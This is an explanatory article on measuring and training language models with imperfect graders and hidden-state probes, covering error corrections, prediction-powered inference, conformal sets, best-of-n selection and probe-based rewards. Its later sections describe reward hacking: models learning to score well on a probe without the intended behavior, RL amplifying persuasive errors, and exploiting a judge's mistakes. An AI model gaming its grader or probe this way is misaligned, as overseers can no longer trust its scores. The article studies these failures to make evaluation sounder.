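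These AUROCs measure how well the probe predicts which questions the model will get right. Hard questions tend to stay hard as a model improves, so AUROC could stay the same even if the model went from 30% to 60% correct while the probe's average prediction stayed at 30%. To track a benchmark score, the probe's average prediction has to change with the model's accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Liu, Lun and colleagues report that the probe's estimate was off by 2.6 points, compared with 23.1 points for running the model on 2% of the problems. That 2% is at most three problems, a baseline that almost any method would beat.

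### Correcting for the grader's errors

When a grader marks each answer as correct or incorrect, the share it accepts depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Together they give

observed rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

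This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 30% and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. The grader accepts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of the answers. The correction gives (0.38 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.30, which matches the true accuracy. The formula also works on new data if only the accuracy changes. If the true accuracy is 60%, the same grader accepts 56% of the answers, and the correction gives 60%.

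The correction becomes inaccurate when a shift changes the grader's error rates. If sensitivity and specificity both fall to 0.65, the grader accepts 44% of the answers from the model with 30% accuracy. The old correction turns this into (0.44 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.40, which is 10 points too high. The error is not visible in the grades, because a model with 40% accuracy and an unchanged grader would also produce 44%.

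An outdated correction can be worse than none. In the code experiments by Campos and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its own BigCodeBench programs, but only 40% of the full set passed the tests. Based on their figures, its specificity was about 0.69 on LiveCodeBench and 0.35 on BigCodeBench, while its sensitivity stayed near 0.8. Applying the correction from LiveCodeBench would raise the estimate for BigCodeBench from 72% to about 83%, further from the true 40%.

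*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two comments on the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Their confidence intervals account for the small number of labeled pairs, but the correction also assumes that both rates hold across the full set, which they list as a limitation. Errors in the rates matter most when the thing being counted is rare. For example, if GPT-5.4 marked 4% of some group of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be about 1%, but it would be zero if the specificity on that group were 0.96 instead of 0.968.

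### Adding a few labels from the new data

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids old error rates by using a small labeled sample from the new data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. In its weighted form, the estimate is

estimate = average label + λ × (average grade on unlabeled items − average grade on labeled items)

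Here a label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and λ sets how much weight the grades get. Suppose 66 of 200 labeled answers (33%) are correct. The grader accepts 42% of these 200 but only 38% of the thousands of unlabeled answers. The labeled sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 33%. With λ = 0.53, it is 0.33 + 0.53 × (0.38 − 0.42) ≈ 0.31.

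The estimate stays sound under shift because both averages of grades come from the new data. However bad the grader is, its expected average is the same on a random labeled sample as on the remaining items, so the bracketed term is zero on average and adds no bias. A shift reduces the benefit of using the grades, which help only to the extent that they correlate with the truth, as the variance of the estimate shows.

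Let Y be the label, G the grade and m the number of labels. If there are many unlabeled items, their average grade has almost no sampling error, and

variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, G) + λ² Var(G)] / m

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, G) / Var(G). Substituting that value gives

variance = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / m, where ρ² = Cov(Y, G)² / (Var(Y) × Var(G))

ρ² is the squared correlation between grade and truth. Labels alone have a variance of Var(Y) / m, so m labels together with the grader are worth m / (1 − ρ²) labels without it.

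For the model with 30% accuracy, Var(Y) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With the original grader, Var(G) = 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236, and the covariance is Var(Y) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.21 × 0.6 = 0.126. This gives ρ² = 0.32, so 200 labels combined with the grader's scores give the same precision as 200 / (1 − 0.32), or about 295, labels alone. After the shift, the covariance falls to 0.063 and Var(G) is 0.246, so ρ² is 0.077 and the equivalent number of labels falls to about 217. The 95% interval is about ±5.2 percentage points with the original grader, ±6.1 with the shifted one and ±6.4 with the 200 labels alone.

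The original form of PPI fixes the weight λ at 1, which relies too heavily on the grades when the grader is weak. The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the same example, again with many unlabeled items. The researcher has 200 labels from the new data, and the table shows how many labels it would take to match each method's precision using labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen row uses those 200 labels to re-estimate sensitivity and specificity.

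| Method | Sensitivity and specificity 0.8 | Both 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 200 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen, new error rates | 95 | 17 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 217 | 127 |
| PPI with the best λ | 295 | 217 |

Even with up-to-date error rates, the correction formula does worse here than ignoring the grader. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which shrinks as the grader gets weaker, so errors in the estimated rates affect the result more. Weighted PPI avoids this by giving a weak grader little weight. But researchers also have to estimate that weight, λ, from the labels, so with few labels a useless grader can make the result slightly worse.

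Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human preferences between pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of each dataset as the labeled sample. For several combinations of judge and dataset, the 90% interval around the win rate from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. Weighted PPI had close to the nominal coverage, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the standard formula for a proportion gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide using only the 41 to 49 labels in each sample. With judges this weak, PPI protected against bias but does not seem to have reduced the number of labels needed.

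A better grader would save more labels. When half of the answers are correct, doubling the value of the labels requires a correlation of 0.71 between the grades and the truth, or a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.85. A probe's unrounded scores can also replace yes-or-no grades, and they often correlate better with the truth because they retain differences in confidence.

All of this assumes that the labeled items are a random sample of the data being evaluated. If reviewers label only the answers that the grader flagged, or only those they find easy to check, the bracketed term no longer averages to zero. Using labels from last month's data brings back the problem of distribution shift, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

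### Guarantees for sets of answers

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. Instead of estimating a model's accuracy, it returns a set of candidate answers for each question and promises that a chosen share of the sets will contain a correct one. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, build such sets from internal signals. The procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to each of N calibration questions with gold answers, and give each distinct answer a score from 0 to 1.
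2. For each question, record 1 minus the score of the best-scoring correct answer. If no sampled answer is correct, record infinity.
3. Sort the N values, with one extra infinity at the end, and choose the threshold so that the desired share lies at or below it.
4. For a new question, keep every sampled answer for which 1 minus its score is no higher than the threshold.

Nine calibration questions give ten values, including the extra infinity. For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is the eighth smallest value. If that value is 0.55, the set includes every answer that scores at least 0.45. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it falls within the first eight at least 80% of the time.

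The guarantee depends on this last step, which requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the probabilities. A poor grader makes the sets larger, but the guaranteed share of them still contains a correct answer. If the test questions are harder than the calibration questions, correct answers tend to get lower scores, so the new values land near the end of the order and more sets contain no correct answer. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a procedure with 80% coverage could cover 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones.

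The internal part of the score measures how much the question helps the model predict its own answer. At each layer, the researchers use the logit lens to find the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with the question in the prompt, then subtract the same average computed without it. They add up these differences over all layers and rescale the sums within each question. The final score gives equal weight to the rescaled sum and to how often the model produced the answer.

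When calibration and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, the sets missed the correct answer 8.7% of the time, averaged over five models, against a target of 10%. When the calibration and test questions came from different subjects, such as two sciences, the sets missed it 11.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% for an earlier method, SConU-Pro. They were also smaller, averaging 1.8 answers instead of 2.2. The target for this second comparison isn't stated, but both methods' average miss rates would exceed a 10% target and meet a 20% one.

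Wang, Kuang and colleagues claim only that internal signals rank answers better under shift, not that they restore the guarantee. Half of their score is the answer's frequency, so these figures don't show how much the internal half contributes. The method also suits short answers better than long text. Sampled descriptions of Tiztoutine would all differ, each with its own mix of true and false claims, and a set of them would be of little use to a reader.

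### Comparing two models

Many evaluations exist to decide which of two models is better. Grading errors that are the same for both models partly cancel in the comparison, but a grader's errors often differ between the two.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 on A's answers. B writes more persuasively, so the grader accepts 35% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. The grader then accepts 56% of A's answers and about 60% of B's. Correcting both rates with A's sensitivity and specificity gives 60% for A and 66% for B. B is actually 5 points behind, but it appears to be about 4 points ahead before the correction and 6 points ahead after it.

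Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this on MMLU-Pro. Two judges assessed answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
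| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers. One comparison that used a single correction for both models ranked the wrong model higher, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. The correction multiplies any mismatch between the models by 1/J, so the mismatch grows about 1.7 times when J is 0.6 and ten times when J is 0.1. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could be less accurate than the raw verdicts.

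Fiedler studied verdicts, but the problem is likely to be worse when each model has a probe on its own hidden states. The two probes have different weights, different training answers and probably different error rates. In *Entropy Sentinel*, the same procedure misestimated accuracy by an average of 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 15 for gpt-oss-20b. If it estimated 60% for both models on a new benchmark, their true accuracies could easily differ by 10 points or more. Using the same questions for both models doesn't help, because the graders differ.

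If a third model reads both models' answers, the grader is at least the same for both, and earlier experiments by Srey and Obeso and their colleagues suggest that this loses little accuracy. But the same grader can have different error rates on different models' answers, as the judges in Fiedler's study did. Obeso and colleagues found that text from smaller models was easier to grade, so comparing a small model with a large one is especially doubtful.

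A fair comparison needs labeled answers from each model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval, before using a shared correction. This removes much of the reduction in labeling that a shared correction was meant to bring. The researcher could instead run weighted PPI separately for each model. With 200 labels per model, accuracies near 30%, and the better grader from the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±7 points if the samples are independent, which is too wide to establish a 5-point lead. Labeling both models' answers to the same questions narrows the interval if the models tend to get the same questions right.

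The same issue arises between versions of a single model, because training changes the hidden states that a probe reads. In *VERA*, Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrain a judge and use hidden states to estimate whether its verdicts are right. They state that the raw score is not a probability, so they convert it to one with a separate calibration for each possible verdict. As the judge changes, they periodically refit the hidden-state directions and the calibrations on newly verified verdicts. A developer who skips this step can't tell whether a higher average score comes from better answers or only from changed hidden states.

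## Selecting and training on the grader's scores

Using a grader's scores can itself cause a distribution shift, unlike the shifts described so far, in which the new data came from outside, such as from another benchmark or a different model. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the selected answers are no longer typical of what the model writes, and a larger share of them are overrated by the grader. Training a model on the scores increases the shift, because the model then writes overrated answers more often.

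### Picking the best of n answers

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct, and a grader scores every correct answer 0.7. It scores 90% of the wrong answers 0.3, but the other 10% are persuasive and score 0.9. The grader's AUROC is 0.90, even though every comparison is between answers to the same question.

The best-scoring of n answers is correct if the sample contains a correct answer and no persuasive error. Persuasive errors make up 5% of all answers and the other errors 45%, so

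P(best-scoring answer is correct) = 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ

| n | Selected answer is correct | Average score of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.78 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.88 |

Selection helps up to about four answers and then does harm, while the average score keeps rising. The grader stays the same, but selection changes the data it grades. Among the answers selected at n = 4, its AUROC is only 0.18, because most of the remaining errors are persuasive ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes the same effect in other decisions, where even an accurate and calibrated model can greatly overestimate the value of the option it rates highest.

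Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show which properties of the scores matter. Going from one answer to two helps if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. With many answers, only the highest scores in each group count. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, accuracy first rises and then falls whenever the correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but the wrong ones have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

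n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is e², or about 7. It roughly indicates where selection starts to go wrong, but it is not the exact best n.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that accuracy instead reaches a ceiling when the grader only accepts or rejects answers. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, the earlier example grader, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, accepts 38% of its answers. Correct answers make up 24 of those 38 percentage points, so an accepted answer is right 63% of the time. Sampling more answers makes the grader more likely to accept one, but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. If the model gets the question right only 2% of the time, the ceiling is 8%. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers for *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found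 this pattern in practice, with more errors among answers that had taken many attempts.

Selection also depends entirely on ranking answers to the same question, which many probes do poorly.

### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times. The model writes several outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A persuasive error that initially appeared in 5% of the answers could become the model's usual answer.

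Training a model against a fixed probe also changes the hidden states the probe reads, so the model can learn to score well on the probe without showing the intended behavior, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found.

### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. Their system works as follows:

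1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe locates the checkable claims, and a second estimates the probability that each is false.
3. For each claim that scores at least 0.7, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, correct or retract the claim in a short passage.
4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Each estimates the probability that the passage resolves the error.
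5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring passages more likely.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, produced the labels. It extracted about 5 million claims from 77,000 of Gemma's answers, checked each claim twice, and found 23% unsupported. It also graded about 659,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims. Before training, 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions. Because retracting is easier, Prasad and colleagues scaled down the reward for it. Gemma checked that each passage was readable and specific, and vague passages received no reward.

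After training, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. The table splits this reduction into three parts, using counts averaged from the study's detailed results.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
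| After subtracting the claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction comes from the context, because Gemma makes fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once the answer contains a correction or retraction. Much of this effect requires no training. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted passages, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, and supervised fine-tuning on the labeled corrections and retractions raised this to 39% in a single run.

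"Resolved" also includes claims that Gemma retracted without giving the correct fact. Of the false claims that the probes caught, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

The 58% includes choosing the best of 32 passages for each claim, but this adds only a point or two after training. Selection helps the original model more. When Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 passages per claim from it, took a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract, and kept the passage the probe scored highest, the success rate rose from 17% to 34%. Selecting by Gemma's own written grades, from 1 to 10, raised it to only 22%. The paper reports a lead of nearly 15 points for the probes, though these rates imply about 13. The success rate with the probes was still rising at 256 passages, so selection had not started to do harm. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's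 written grades made the model produce more false claims.

Training made the model less likely to maintain true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The original Gemma maintained 29 to 43% of these claims, depending on the run, while the trained model maintained almost none. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, so training did not encourage the model to learn when a flag was wrong. The 13-point figure already subtracts the true claims that the model wrongly changed, about 0.9 per answer.

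In about 3% of answers, a bad intervention disrupted the text. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote partway through its answer that it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,000 in search fees alone. The $3,800 doesn't include the training labels, which would have cost very roughly $60,000 at the same price per search request, but later training runs can reuse them.

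### The classifier in use

The probe that detects false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In use, with passages inserted, its precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) was 0.85 and its recall (the share of false claims it flagged) was 0.56. These figures do not establish a large drop in performance, because AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds, while precision and recall describe a single threshold, here 0.7, which Prasad and colleagues had not tuned for this test. Precision also depends on how common false claims are.

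The conditions in use also differed from those in validation. In validation, the probe read the original model's hidden states and scored claims that Gemini had marked. In use, it read the trained model's hidden states and scored claims that the first probe had located.

A rough calculation shows that the two sets of figures are compatible. If the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 0.94, a threshold that catches 56% of false claims flags about 2% of true ones. About 16% of the claims in these answers were false, so the precision would be 0.84, almost exactly the observed value. The classifier may therefore have lost little or no ranking ability, and the low recall may reflect a strict threshold.

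### Reading the reward from a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read hidden states from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text that the model in training had written. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text. If the probes had read that model's own hidden states, it could also have raised its reward by changing those states without improving its corrections.

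After training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward to choose among 32 passages. The success rate was about 55% whether they read the reward from the frozen copy or the trained model, so a user can run the system without keeping a second copy in memory. But this doesn't show that the frozen copy was unnecessary during training, because nothing in training had pushed the trained model's states toward a higher score. A frozen copy also doesn't stop a model from finding text that the probe overrates. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probes in this case, but say that more training could change this.

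Prasad and colleagues' evaluation can't rule out that the model learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Gemini produced both the training labels and the final scores, using the same prompts and tools. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the model learns to write that kind and the evaluation counts it as a success. The 13 points from resolved claims are most exposed to this problem. The other 45 are less exposed, since the reward applied only to corrections and retractions, not to ordinary claims. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of text.

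### Multi-Head ProbeRM

Factual claims are only one part of what a developer may want to reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, built a grader that scores any response on accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models, through a small set of added weights, to predict which of two responses people prefer, using 95,017 pairs. They then froze the model and trained five linear probes on its hidden states at six layers. The labels were scores from 1 to 5 that two other language models, DeepSeek-4.1-flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, gave to the responses in 9,400 pairs. Each probe computes

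s_k = 1 + 4 × sigmoid(w_k · z + b_k)

where z is the combined and standardized hidden-state vector. The overall score is the average of the five.

The table gives accuracy in percent. RM-Bench tests whether a grader notices small errors when length and formatting vary. The education set contains 1,000 pairs of responses from real applications, with preferences from professional teachers. Skywork is a model trained to output a single preference score, and GLM5.3-flash is a general-purpose model prompted to judge.

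| Grader | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Education | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Head ProbeRM, 4B | 68.2 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| Multi-Head ProbeRM, 8B | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| Skywork, 8B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 64.7 |
| GLM5.3-flash | 68.8 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 60.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 52.3 | 51.3 | 70.6 | 54.4 | 57.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter version narrowly has the best mean, but other graders beat it on two of the four benchmarks. It needs one pass over each response and ran the whole suite about 20 times faster than a judge of the same size that compares responses using written criteria. Splitting the score into five parts adds little accuracy. A single probe trained on the average of the five labels had a mean of 67.0 with the larger model and 65.9 with the smaller one.

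The separate scores are meant to show why a response did badly. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model damage 200 good responses on one criterion at a time, and people corrected the edits. The matching probe's score always fell the most, but the drop was 0.93 for clarity and only 0.15 for accuracy. The edits may not have been equally severe. Still, a model trained on the average score might gain more from writing more clearly than from getting its facts right. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the scores, so this is untested.

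### When a more accurate grader trains a worse model

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't reliably predict how well it works in training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on science questions with rewards from probes on frozen judges of four sizes. Each probe estimated whether an answer met the criteria written for that question. On fixed answers, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. But training with the smaller judge's probe raised the model's score from 0.23 to 0.64, while training with the larger judge's probe raised it only to 0.51. Rewards based on the larger judge's written verdicts raised it to 0.59.

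Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many of the model's answers nearly the same extreme score. The training method compares answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from them when their rewards are equal. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same problem and recommends measuring how much the reward varies across the current model's outputs before training on that reward.

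GPT-4o provided both the probes' labels and the final scores for Xie and colleagues, as Gemini did for Prasad and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also ran two checks that did not depend on GPT-4o. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer in 72. On GPQA, which has gold answers, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, a much smaller gain than in GPT-4o's scores on the training task.
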